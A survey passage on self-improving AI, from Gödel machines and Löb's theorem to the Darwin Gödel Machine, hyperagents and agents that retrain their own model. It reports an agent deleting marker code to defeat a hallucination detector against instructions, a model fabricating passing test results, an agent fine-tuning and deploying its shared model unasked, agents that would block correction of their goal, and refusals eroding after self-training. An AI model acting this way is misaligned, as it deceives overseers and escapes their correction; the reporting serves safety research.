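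3. The conclusion of step 2 is the sentence L itself, so T has now proved L.
4. By step 2, φ is true.

T can carry out all these steps, so it proves φ. This works even if φ is "0 = 1", so a system that could prove, for every statement, that the statement is true if the system proves it would also prove false statements.

Schmidhuber argued that a single proof covers all later rewrites, because the utility of making a rewrite includes the effects of those that follow. This holds for any proof the machine finds, but Löb's theorem makes such proofs harder to find. Even doubling the proof searcher's speed becomes less obviously good, because a faster searcher also makes its rewrites sooner, which helps only if they are improvements. Leaving the code alone does not avoid the difficulty either. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) explains that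 the agent cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound.

There are several partial solutions. The successor can use weaker axioms, which the agent can prove reliable. But the axioms then get weaker with each replacement, so a machine with 100 levels of axioms could make at most 100 such replacements. *Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests that the successor should only prove theorems, not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may change. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) finds that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents can reason about themselves, and proposes two logics that avoid this.

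Another approach is to reason without certainty. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, since they do not need to prove that each of a successor's actions will succeed. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, sketched conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility would keep their properties from one version to the next. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* describes it as plausible that a program that makes estimates from arguments, without full proofs, could trust itself. But nobody yet has a clear picture of how such a program would work.

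People routinely prove facts about particular programs without first proving that their logic is reliable. That approach works well for a new sorting routine, but less well for a new proof searcher, whose future decisions nobody can list in advance.

### Would the machine change its own goal?

A program that can rewrite all its code can also rewrite its utility function. If it replaced the function with one that always returns 1, it could get the maximum score for doing nothing. Schmidhuber says a Gödel machine would not do this, because it has to prove that the change is useful according to its current utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) reached a similar conclusion for an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain.

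*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) investigates when this conclusion fails. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and also the utility function, or the whole rule for choosing actions, that it will use at the next step. The paper compares three kinds of agent that calculate the value of the future differently.

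Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 after each move. It finds a bug in the interface that lets it set its own utility function to a constant 1. In this illustration with invented numbers, each later reward counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before it, so the highest possible total is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Playing chess properly earns an average of 0.5 a move, or 5 in total. After the change, the program would play carelessly and win nothing.

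| Kind of agent | How it calculates future value | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | With the utility function it will have at each future moment | 5 | **10** |
| Ignorant | With its present utility function, as if its way of choosing moves could not change | 5 | 5 |
| Realistic | With its present utility function and the moves it would really make after the change | **5** | 0.5 |

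The hedonistic agent changes its goal. The ignorant agent finds no difference between the options, so it may ruin itself by accident. The realistic agent keeps its goal because changing it would earn only the 0.5 for the current move. Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts by acting optimally, every later version it chooses will also act optimally according to the original utility function.

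The theorem covers only changes to the agent's utility function, so the chess program could still cheat by tampering with the software that reports who has won. Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent already knows what each self-modification would do.

Keeping the original goal is also a disadvantage if the goal is wrong. In the four-server example, the administrator entered the batch job's values in the wrong unit. A realistic agent would calculate that correcting the mistake lowers its utility, so it would prevent the correction if it could. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent may also remove its ability to learn a better goal from people.

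### Small errors that grow

Real programs rarely find the best possible action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied agents that may fall short of the best expected total by a small amount ε. An agent of this kind may choose a later version of itself that performs much worse. Let γ be the discount factor, 0.9 in the chess example. A loss of δ at step t counts today as only γ^(t−1) × δ. The agent tolerates this as long as it is no more than ε, so the loss at step t can be as large as

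δ = ε / γ^(t−1),

up to the highest possible total, 1/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the possible loss reaches the maximum of 10 after 66 steps. An agent that starts within 0.1 per cent of the best result could therefore end up with nothing.

Errors in an agent's knowledge do not grow in this way. If an agent always finds the best action but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it loses at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it runs. It still rejects any change that looks worse under its nearly correct utility function.

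The formula gives the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not predict that every such agent will deteriorate so quickly. They also assumed that the agent can modify itself without restriction and that nobody corrects it. But no agent can optimise perfectly in a complicated environment, so the reassuring result for realistic agents does not by itself guarantee that a real program will keep its goal.

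### Keeping the ability to learn

A self-modifying program may also lose its ability to learn. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) examines when a learner that changes itself keeps the standard guarantee of learning theory. Under this guarantee, a learner given enough examples will probably come close to the best rule available to it, wherever the examples come from.

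This depends on the capacity (technically, the VC dimension) of the family of rules from which the learner chooses. Capacity is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. In the discount example from the previous section, rules that give a discount from some amount upwards have a capacity of 1. They can grant or refuse the discount for any single order, but they cannot grant it for 50 euros and refuse it for 100. A program that can decide separately for each of 1,000 amounts has a capacity of 1,000, and its successes on past orders are no evidence that it will be right about the other amounts.

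Wang, Dorchen and Jin proved that the guarantee still holds if and only if the full set of rules the learner could reach by changing itself has a fixed limit on its capacity. One of their examples is a learner that separates two classes of points with a curve and keeps switching to more complicated curves. Each switch may fit the existing data better, but without a limit the learner can eventually fit any data, including noise.

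In this model, the learner makes a change when it has a proof that the change will immediately increase its utility. A Gödel machine that counts rewards over its whole life would take into account the reward it would lose by learning badly later, provided it could prove anything about that loss. Requiring a proof does not protect against that loss if the goal covers only the near future.

The proposed remedy is to accept a change only if it meets two conditions. The new version must choose from a family of rules that was fixed beforehand and has a capacity of at most K. It must also reduce the error on a separate set of n test examples by at least 2ε + τ, where ε is the largest likely difference between measured and true error. The threshold includes ε twice because the old version may be better than it looked and the new one worse. Each accepted change then lowers the true error by at least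 τ, with high probability. If the error starts at 30 per cent, the best possible is 10 per cent and τ is one percentage point, the learner can make at most 20 changes.

The conditions are strict. Apart from a constant factor, ε is √((K + ln(1/δ))/n), where δ is the accepted chance of failure and n is the number of test examples. With K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.10, so a change would have to reduce the measured error by more than 20 percentage points. With a million test examples, a reduction of just over two points would be enough.

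Learning may still succeed without the guarantee, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible source of data and real data are usually more regular. The theory also assumes that the source never changes, which is unrealistic for a program whose own actions affect what it observes.

The rule also needs protection, because a learner that could edit the rule might raise its own utility by weakening it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin suggest making the rule unchangeable, having something outside the learner enforce it, or applying a similar rule to every change to it. They do not claim to have solved the problem. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies their result to human oversight and argues that an agent could modify itself until it could no longer learn anything general from a limited number of corrections.

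### What has been built

Nobody has built a complete Gödel machine. Schmidhuber's paper ends with the practical question of which theorems to give the machine at the start so that it does not have to prove them from scratch. A 2015 paper by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar took one step towards an implementation by using HOL, a logic for computer-checked proofs, to reason about HOL's own proofs. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) assessed that paper.

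Other researchers kept the name but replaced the proofs with tests. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, a 2026 conference paper, Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues present a coding agent as an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine. They found that an agent's score on a coding benchmark poorly predicts its potential for further self-improvement. The original theorem avoids this problem in principle because it takes into account the value of all later changes.

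Schmidhuber had to answer the objection that computers could not prove difficult theorems without human help. This objection is much weaker now that language models can write long proofs for a computer to check. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin argues that progress in language models and verification makes it worth returning to programs that inspect and change themselves. She proposes that each modification come with a proof, so that engineers can still establish properties of the whole system.

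Engineers can require proof of a property other than "this change increases expected utility". Proving that a change increases expected utility would require a description of the machine's whole environment. To prove that a new version never writes outside its own memory, engineers need only describe the programming language and the hardware. They can also require a proof that the new version gives the same answers as the old one, which would still allow a program to make itself faster.

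Requiring a proof of this kind could have ruled out the wrong patches in the discount example. If the shop states that orders of 100 euros or more get 10 euros off and all others pay full price, only patch A can be proved correct. But if it requires only that no customer pays more than the order is worth, all three patches meet the requirement. Someone still has to state what the program should do, and a proof cannot show that they have stated it correctly.

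Engineers can avoid much of the Löbian obstacle by keeping the proof checker outside the program that changes. The checker can be a small, fixed program that rejects invalid proofs, so proofs can be used even if their source is unreliable. The changing program then never has to prove that its own reasoning is sound. However, it lacks the freedom that Schmidhuber wanted for it, because only people can improve the checker or change the requirements.

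## The Darwin Gödel Machine: agents that rewrite their own code and are tested

A Gödel machine needs a proof before it changes its own code, and a program can rarely find one. It is much easier to build a program that makes a change and then measures the result. Douglas Lenat of Stanford University built such a program, called Eurisko, in the early 1980s.

### Eurisko

Eurisko looked for new ideas in eight subjects, including number theory, chip design and a war game in which players design fleets. It also looked for better heuristics, the rules of thumb that guided its search. Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983) that the program stored each heuristic as a record with dozens of named fields. He had tried automatically changing heuristics written as ordinary code, but the results were almost always useless. Changing individual fields usually produced a rule that at least made sense.

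One field, called Worth, held a score of up to 1,000. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, an energy gun in the fleet game started at 500 and fell to 100, while more useful weapons rose. Another field named each record's creator. At first this was always Lenat, but the names of heuristics gradually appeared too, as they produced records.

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko made soon reached a worth of 999. Lenat did not understand why until he watched it run and saw that it added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a highly rated new conjecture appeared. This worked because Eurisko rewarded heuristics for their discoveries and let them edit the record of who had made them.

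Lenat had stored the program's main control loop in the same editable form, so that Eurisko could improve it too. Its changes to the loop always caused bugs, which he attributed partly to the program's poor knowledge of programming.

### One round of the Darwin Gödel Machine

Language models are far better programmers. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used one to build coding agents that rewrite their own harness. It replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark test.

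The Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one agent, which consists of Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a deliberately simple harness with two tools. One runs commands, and the other displays and overwrites files, but only whole ones. Every later agent descends from this first agent, and an archive stores those that work.

Each round begins with the choice of a parent from the archive. If α is the share of benchmark tasks that an agent has solved and n is the number of its working children, its weight is

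w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. High scores raise the weight and existing children lower it, so the system also tries agents with few children. A childless agent that solves 50 per cent of the tasks has a weight of 0.5, about ten times the 0.047 of a childless agent that solves 20 per cent. Once the better agent has ten children, its weight falls to 0.045, and the weaker one becomes slightly more likely to be the next parent.

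Next, another model, OpenAI's o1, diagnoses a failure using the parent's code, the log of a task that the parent failed, the parent's patch, and the benchmark's hidden tests with their results. It must propose one general improvement, written as a problem report. The parent then works on this report like any other programming task, except that it is editing a copy of its own code. Because o1 is given the hidden tests, its proposals could have included the answers. Zhang and colleagues checked the logs and the code changes by hand and found no sign of this.

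The new agent first attempts ten SWE-bench tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. If it solves over 40 per cent of these 60 tasks and ranks among the two best agents, it attempts another 140. The archive keeps every agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. In the main run of 80 rounds, about half of the new agents could still edit code.

The model weights, the rule for choosing parents, the instructions for o1, the benchmark and the condition for entering the archive all stay fixed. The agents' changes therefore belong in the third row of the table of levels, which covers code. No agent can alter the test it will face, but its changes do influence later ones, since an agent with a better editing tool also uses it to edit itself.

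### From 20 to 50 per cent

The starting agent solved 20.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, and its best descendant solved 50.0 per cent. A separate run on Polyglot, a benchmark with tasks in several programming languages, raised the score on the full benchmark from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent.

Many of the changes are ones a human developer might have made. The agents gained tools for viewing selected lines of a file and replacing a single passage. They also began making several attempts at a task, taking earlier attempts into account, and having a model choose the best.

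The same aim could lead to very different code. Two agents came from proposals for more precise file editing that differed in their details. One agent kept the old command and added options for changing single lines or words, and it solved 23.3 per cent of its tasks. The other had a new command that replaces an exact piece of text and fails if the text occurs more than once. It solved 40.5 per cent, and many later agents descended from it. The editing command may not explain the whole difference in scores, because the better agent's parent could already display part of a file.

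Zhang and colleagues also ran simpler versions of the system to find out which parts mattered. The Polyglot scores here are for a subset of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: each change builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the starting agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
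| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive mattered most, because without it one bad change handicapped every later agent. The archive let the system return to earlier agents and keep changes that helped only later. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent, for example, had scored lower than their own parents.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could achieve most of its improvement without self-modification. When the simple starting agent wrote every change, the score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 in the full system. The 11-point difference is the main evidence that an agent that is better at programming is also better at improving itself. The share of new agents that worked also supports this, at 51.3 per cent in the full system against 32.5 per cent when the starting agent wrote them. However, the versions ran for the same number of rounds on unequal budgets. The full SWE-bench run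 took two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the runs without the archive or without self-modification cost about $10,000 each.

Zhang and colleagues then kept the best harness and replaced the model inside it. On SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0 per cent of the tasks in the original harness and 59.5 per cent in the new one. OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. On Polyglot, the new harness raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 32.0 to 33.3 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. They present the Polyglot gains too as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, but each gain is about three tasks out of 225.

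### How one lineage defeated its detector

When it had a long history to read, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as ordinary text without running the command. In one log, it wrote that six database tests had passed in 0.001 seconds, though no test had run. Sakana AI, which developed the system with the University of British Columbia, explains in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the false report stayed in the agent's history, so the agent went on as if its code had passed the tests.

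Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine to look for a remedy in a separate run of 150 rounds. Each time a tool really ran, the harness wrote special markers into the history. When the model imitated such an entry in its own text, it tended to copy the markers too, so a detector searched the model's text for them. On each of three tasks, an agent earned one point for producing no false reports and a second if it also used a tool in every call to the model, so the best possible average was 2.

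The researchers hid the detector's code from the agents, because they had found that agents defeated it more often when they could see it.

One lineage made progress on the real problem, false reports of tool use. Its agents kept better records of tool use and removed reports from the model's text when no tool had run. The best scored 1.67. Another lineage reached a perfect 2.0 after two changes. In the second, the agent deleted the lines that wrote the markers and began recording tool use in a different format, although its instructions said not to change the markers. The model then had no markers to copy, so the detector found none, and the agent got a perfect score whether or not its reports were true.

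The researchers discovered this through the archive, which stores every change along with the agent that made it. Anyone who reads the change can see the deleted lines. The deletion was not apparent from the score, because this agent scored higher than the one that had partly solved the problem.

The change doesn't prove that the model was trying to cheat. A model that writes many plausible edits will sometimes write one that disables a detector, and a process that favours high scores will then favour that edit. Eurisko's heuristic rose to the top in the same way, without a language model. The researchers had protected the markers only with a sentence in the instructions, and the code that wrote the markers was part of the harness that the agent could change. The agent could not have changed a separate program that ran the tools and kept its own log.

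### Hyperagents

The Darwin Gödel Machine works partly because its benchmark tasks and its self-modification are both programming. An agent that became better at writing poetry would not become better at editing its own code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this dependence by making the method of self-modification editable too.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. Its task agent does the work that is scored, and its meta agent edits the whole program, including the meta agent itself. The meta agent receives the code, the earlier results and the number of rounds left, and chooses what to change without a fixed diagnosis by o1. Hyperagents only partly reach the last row of the table of levels, because the choice of parents, the tests and the model weights are still fixed.

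On Polyglot, hyperagents improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had. Zhang and colleagues also tried two tasks outside ordinary programming. In one, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper. In the other, it writes a reward function, the formula a learning algorithm uses to train a simulated four-legged robot. They ran each version five times and reported the median score on new test tasks.

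| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, as built for coding | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents, full system | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Existing solution by people | 0.63 | 0.35 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 on paper decisions overstates the improvement, because the starting agent scored 0 for giving its answers in the wrong format, and flipping a coin would score about 0.5. The lead over the version that people had adapted by hand could also be due to chance. But hyperagents did at least as well as that version without anyone adapting them to either task, which the original system could not do.

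Some hyperagents built tools to track their own progress. One wrote software to compare scores across rounds. Another kept notes, and in round 66 it recorded that its accuracy on paper decisions had dropped to 52 per cent because it was accepting 94 per cent of the papers. It attributed this to an over-correction in the previous round and set stricter criteria for the next version.

To test whether the meta agents had become better at making improvements, Zhang and colleagues moved meta agents from these runs to the new task of grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. Each had 50 rounds to improve the simple starting task agent and could not change itself. The median result was 0.62, compared with 0 for the original meta agent under the same conditions. Moving only an improved task agent gave 0.10. The meta agents' improvements were therefore useful beyond the tasks on which they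 were developed.

It is less clear that such gains keep building on one another. When complete hyperagents ran for 200 rounds on the grading task, those with earlier experience clearly had a faster start, but they reached 0.64 compared with 0.61 for those without it, a difference that may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that speeds itself up.

The researchers ran all code in isolated containers without general internet access, limited its time and memory, and logged every change. They also withheld the final test tasks from the agents. They note that this stops agents from learning the answers in advance, but an agent can still find a way to raise its training score without doing the task better. They warn that self-improving systems may change faster than people can check them, and that isolation and controlled tests may then no longer be enough.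 They see safety more as weighing a system's benefits against how much trust people are willing to place in it than as providing absolute guarantees.

This leaves open how anyone would know the trust was justified. The fixed tests are one of the few ways to find out, yet Zhang and colleagues list making the evaluation process editable as one of their future directions. They have already run preliminary experiments in which the system changes how it chooses parents.

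### Later systems

Much of the work since then has looked for better ways to decide which agent to modify and what to show it. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes the first decision by pooling the results of each agent and all its descendants, so a mediocre agent with successful offspring is chosen more often. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that rule but gives the agent more evidence. The agent may see its own logs from two tasks, which helps to distinguish a recurring weakness from a one-off failure, or it may see how an agent from another lineage handled the same task.

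Liu and colleagues compared their own system with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, using a small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, with 200 task attempts and 24 self-modifications for each system. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the starting agent solved 68.3 per cent, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's best agent 73.3 per cent and their own 78.3 per cent. On a Polyglot subset, the corresponding scores were 50.8, 77.9 and 93.2 per cent.

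Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, removed benchmark testing from the self-improvement process. In their system, ELITE, the model reads its harness, proposes several improvements and builds each one separately from the same parent. It then compares the programs and writes one successor that combines the compatible parts. Automatic checks confirm only that the successor runs and can use its tools. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, ELITE raised the score from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent but took 8.8 times as long, and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 88.3 per cent but took 3.2 times as long. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, ELITE's performance collapsed.

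Other systems change when the modification happens or how it is tested. Live-SWE-agent adds tools to its harness while working on a task, according to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). AIDE², which appears in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation hidden from it. The Red Queen Gödel Machine improves the evaluators along with the agents. This could help with work that has no fixed test, such as reviewing papers, but a blind spot shared by the agents and evaluators could go unnoticed unless people also check the evaluators. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) reports that the researchers regard this work as preliminary.

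### How much the gains prove

The rise from 20 to 50 per cent is too large to be luck, since a score of 50 per cent on 200 tasks has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 11-point lead over the version without self-modification is less certain. Its standard error is about five points if both scores come from 200 tasks, and that excludes variation between runs. In three runs on Polyglot, the full system averaged 40.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so the lead on SWE-bench is probably real if runs there vary as little.

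Picking the best of many agents also inflates the result. Suppose 40 agents would each solve 40 per cent of all possible tasks, and each attempts 60. Their scores will vary by chance with a standard error of 6.3 points, and the best score will typically be about 54 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine's extra 140 tasks remove most of this inflation. The top agent solved about 32 of the first 60 tasks and would solve about 56 of the others, for a total of 88 out of 200, or 44 per cent. A bias of four points remains because the first 60 tasks are used both to choose the agent and to calculate its final score. Results based on only 60 tasks need more caution, such as the Mendel Gödel Machine's five-point lead on SWE-bench Verified, which is a difference of three tasks.

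An agent may also adapt to the particular benchmark. Zhang and colleagues tested for this by running their best SWE-bench agent on Polyglot, which had not been used to develop it. It solved 28.9 per cent of the tasks, about twice the starting agent's share. The best Polyglot agent improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0 to 24.5 per cent. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent gained 27 points on Polyglot but fell from 16.7 to 13.3 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, where the Mendel Gödel Machine's agent rose to 26.7 per cent. Liu and colleagues add that some of the benchmark material may have been in the models' training data.

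The benchmarks are also flawed. OpenAI's audit found many broken tasks in SWE-bench Pro. Unless Ren and colleagues' 60 tasks include a much smaller share of broken ones than the full benchmark, their scores above 85 per cent include some passes on broken tasks.

Better models have raised scores by more than self-modification has. The starting agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 20 per cent of its SWE-bench tasks in 2025. A year later, Liu and colleagues' starting agent solved 68 per cent with a small open model, before modifying itself. The comparison is rough because the harnesses and tasks differed. But the harness still matters with newer models. The stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 45 per cent of the tasks in Liu and colleagues' original harness and 75 per cent in their improved one.

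If, as ELITE suggests, a model can improve a harness almost as much by reading its code as other systems do by testing hundreds of attempts, it may mostly be applying what it learned in training about good harnesses. Progress could then slow once the harness contains those ideas. The Darwin Gödel Machine's results with an older model suggest that testing and selection also contributed, so both explanations may be partly right.

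Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that passing a test shows only that one piece of software works under the conditions tested. To show that an agent has improved, they say, researchers should compare it with a frozen earlier version on new tasks, under the same conditions, and report what got worse as well as what got better. The two versions would also need to spend the same amount, since some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents simply make several attempts at each task.

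### Models that help to build their successors

AI companies use a broader form of this process, in which models help to build the next generation under human direction. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 per cent of the company's code contributions in September. In a September post, the company estimated that Claude had led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's descendants, a new generation of models has new weights, so reading the code changes is not enough to tell how it will behave. There is also far more code to read, because Anthropic's engineers each contributed over 45 times as much per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

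## An agent that retrained its own model without being asked

The Darwin Gödel Machine's designers built it to modify itself, but they kept its model weights fixed. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published on 16 September 2026, describes a coding agent that changed the weights of its own model during a routine repair. Irregular, which tests the security of AI models, wanted to know whether an ordinary maintenance request could lead an agent to do this, and what made it more likely.

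### The repair

The experiments used an open-weights model, which anyone can download, run and alter. Some companies run such models on their own machines to save money, protect their data and keep control of the system, and they may use one model for several jobs. In Irregular's set-up, one copy of the model ran a coding agent, another ran an application that the agent maintained, and both copies loaded the same weights.

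The application translated plain English into kelp, a query language that Irregular had made up. For example, a request to add a column containing the rating minus 1.09 to a table called "rows" should produce

`kelp.alter(table='rows').derive(rating_new=rating - 1.09)`

At the start, the application got 0 per cent of the test queries right.

Irregular told the agent that users were getting incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly. The instruction did not mention training, weights or installing a new model. The agent had access to the application's code, testing tools, training software, the model's weights and the means to deploy a new version. It concluded that the model it shared with the application was causing the errors, fine-tuned it and replaced the old version. The application and every new instance of the coding agent then ran on the new model.

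This change belongs in the fourth row of the table of levels. The old model chose the training data for its successor, so it influenced how later agents would behave on tasks unrelated to kelp.

### What the instruction left open

The agent could have satisfied the request with several other repairs. It could have added a description of kelp to the text the application sends to the model with each query. It could have written an ordinary program to translate the simpler queries. Or it could have fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for the application alone, leaving the coding agent unchanged.

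All these repairs could score the same on a test of kelp queries, but their effects differ. Adding a description of kelp or a translation program would change only the application, and a programmer could read either one. A separate fine-tuned copy of the model is harder to inspect, but its faults would also stay within the application. Fine-tuning the shared model changes every service that uses it. Nothing in the goal was wrong, but it was incomplete because the instruction gave the agent no reason to prefer a narrower repair.

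### What made fine-tuning more likely

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had training tools and the model's weights, and less often when there was a clear way to fix the problem in the application's code. The choice therefore depended partly on conditions that a system's owners can set in advance.

Whether an agent retrained its own model also depended on the model's ability. Irregular found that capable models proposed fine-tuning even when neither the task nor the project's files suggested it. They completed the update less reliably, since they had to prepare suitable data, run the training and install the result. Better models will probably complete more of the updates they propose, so companies should not rely on these failures for protection.

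### Two permissions that nobody had considered together

Training and installing models are both ordinary engineering work. A company might let an agent train models because engineers need to experiment, and a model that stays in a test folder affects no users. It might let the same agent install models because developers regularly publish new versions, which somebody has normally tested first.

The first permission is reasonable assuming the trained model stays in the folder, and the second assuming somebody has checked the model before it goes into service. An agent that trains a model and then installs it violates both assumptions without exceeding either permission. Irregular argues that this combination can produce lasting changes that nobody has separately authorised.

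Such combinations are easy to overlook. An agent with 20 permissions has 190 pairs of them (20 × 19 / 2), and a reviewer who approves permissions one at a time never looks at the pairs. The AWS outage had a similar cause, since each precaution that contributed to it was sensible by itself.

### What else changed in the model

Irregular demonstrated two side effects. In one experiment, the updated model learned sensitive information and could later reproduce it without access to the original source. This can bypass ordinary access restrictions. If a company lets only three people open a file, but an agent includes the file in its training data, anyone who uses the new model may be able to obtain the contents. Deleting the file does not remove what the model has learned.

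In the other experiment, the update removed a refusal that the model had learned. Both side effects reached every service and coding agent that used the shared model, including those with no connection to the original fault.

A test of kelp queries would reveal neither problem, so an agent that checks its work only against the complaint it received could honestly report success. The owners would have to test for refusals and leaked data separately, and they can only test for side effects they think of. The demonstrations show that both problems can occur, but a company would have to measure how often they occur in its own system.

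### Does this say much about ordinary deployments?

Irregular gave the agent everything it needed to retrain the model, including the weights and training tools, and chose a language that the model could not translate at all. One could object that an agent in that position will naturally try training. Many companies also use models that run on the developer's computers, where a customer's agent cannot change the weights. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises treating changes to a model's own weights as out of scope for production systems.

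The objection limits how far the result applies. The chance that a maintenance task leads to an unrequested update is roughly

P(access) × P(proposal, given access) × P(completion, given a proposal).

Irregular's experiments are about the second and third factors, while the objection is about the first, access. If few agents have the necessary access, such updates will be rare across the industry. But the industry average understates the risk for a company that has granted it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company's agent proposes fine-tuning in 20 per cent of suitable tasks and completes a quarter of those updates. The chance of an unrequested update is then 5 per cent per task, and the chance of at least one over 50 independent tasks is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 per cent.

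Some developers grant this access deliberately. *SIA-W* describes an agent that first improves its harness and then trains its own weights on feedback from the task. On a test of classifying legal charges, doing both scored 16 percentage points higher than improving the harness alone. Gains of that size give companies a reason to ignore the guide's advice.

Agents can also have wider access than people think. Martin (2026) reports in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left test machines open to the internet while the models on them were told they had no access. Companies could find out how common the conditions for self-modification are by counting the agents that can read their model's weights, run training and replace the model in service.

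### When changing is part of the design

An agent can also lose safe behaviour through changes that its designers intended it to make. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) called this "misevolution" and looked for it in agents that updated their model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which an agent carries out and combines its steps). The researchers measured what happened to safety after the updates, but they chose agents that already had a method of updating themselves, so the study provides little evidence about how often an agent would do so unasked.

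Three of the experiments used the same 160 requests for malicious code, which a safe agent should refuse. The table shows how many the agent refused before and after the updates.

| What changed | How it changed | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (7 billion) | The model trained on coding tasks that it had invented | 50 (31.3%) | 1 (0.6%) |
| Model weights (14 billion) | The same method with a larger model | 52 (32.5%) | 8 (5.0%) |
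| Memory | A coding agent saved strategies from earlier tasks | 159 (99.4%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| Workflow | A search program rearranged the steps to score better on coding tasks | 58 (36.3%) | 9 (5.6%) |

The models in the first two rows refused only about a third of the requests before self-training, so their safeguards were already weak. But the decline also appeared on broader tests. On one with over 21,000 harmful questions, the share of safe answers from four self-trained models fell by 5.7 to 9.4 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Shao and colleagues found that this could happen even when the self-made training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. They suggest that developers usually add safety training late, and that it is shallow enough for further training to weaken it. Training the same models for as long on human-written tasks would show whether self-made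 data are any worse.

Another agent, which operates a computer by clicking and typing, trained on tasks chosen in response to its own failures. Its rate of completed unsafe actions rose from 39.5 to 55.3 per cent. Before the training, it refused a request to put a horrifying picture into an ordinary video to frighten viewers, but afterwards it complied.

### Memory, tools and workflow

The third row of the table matters most for the objection about access, because the agent's weights never changed. Only its memory did, which puts the change close to the first row of the table of levels. The memory was text that the model read before each task, containing strategies the agent had collected while fixing ordinary software problems from SWE-bench Verified. With this memory, the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell by 45 percentage points, and the share of requests for which it produced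 working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. Any company that lets an agent keep notes from one task to the next has given it this kind of access.

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from its memories. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases in which a history of successful actions pointed towards a bad decision. In one, a medical agent had learned that reassurance earned good feedback, so it suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. Seven leading models acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8 per cent of the cases on average, and never did so without the memories. The researchers wrote the histories themselves, so the figure measures how models respond to misleading memories, not how often they acquire them.

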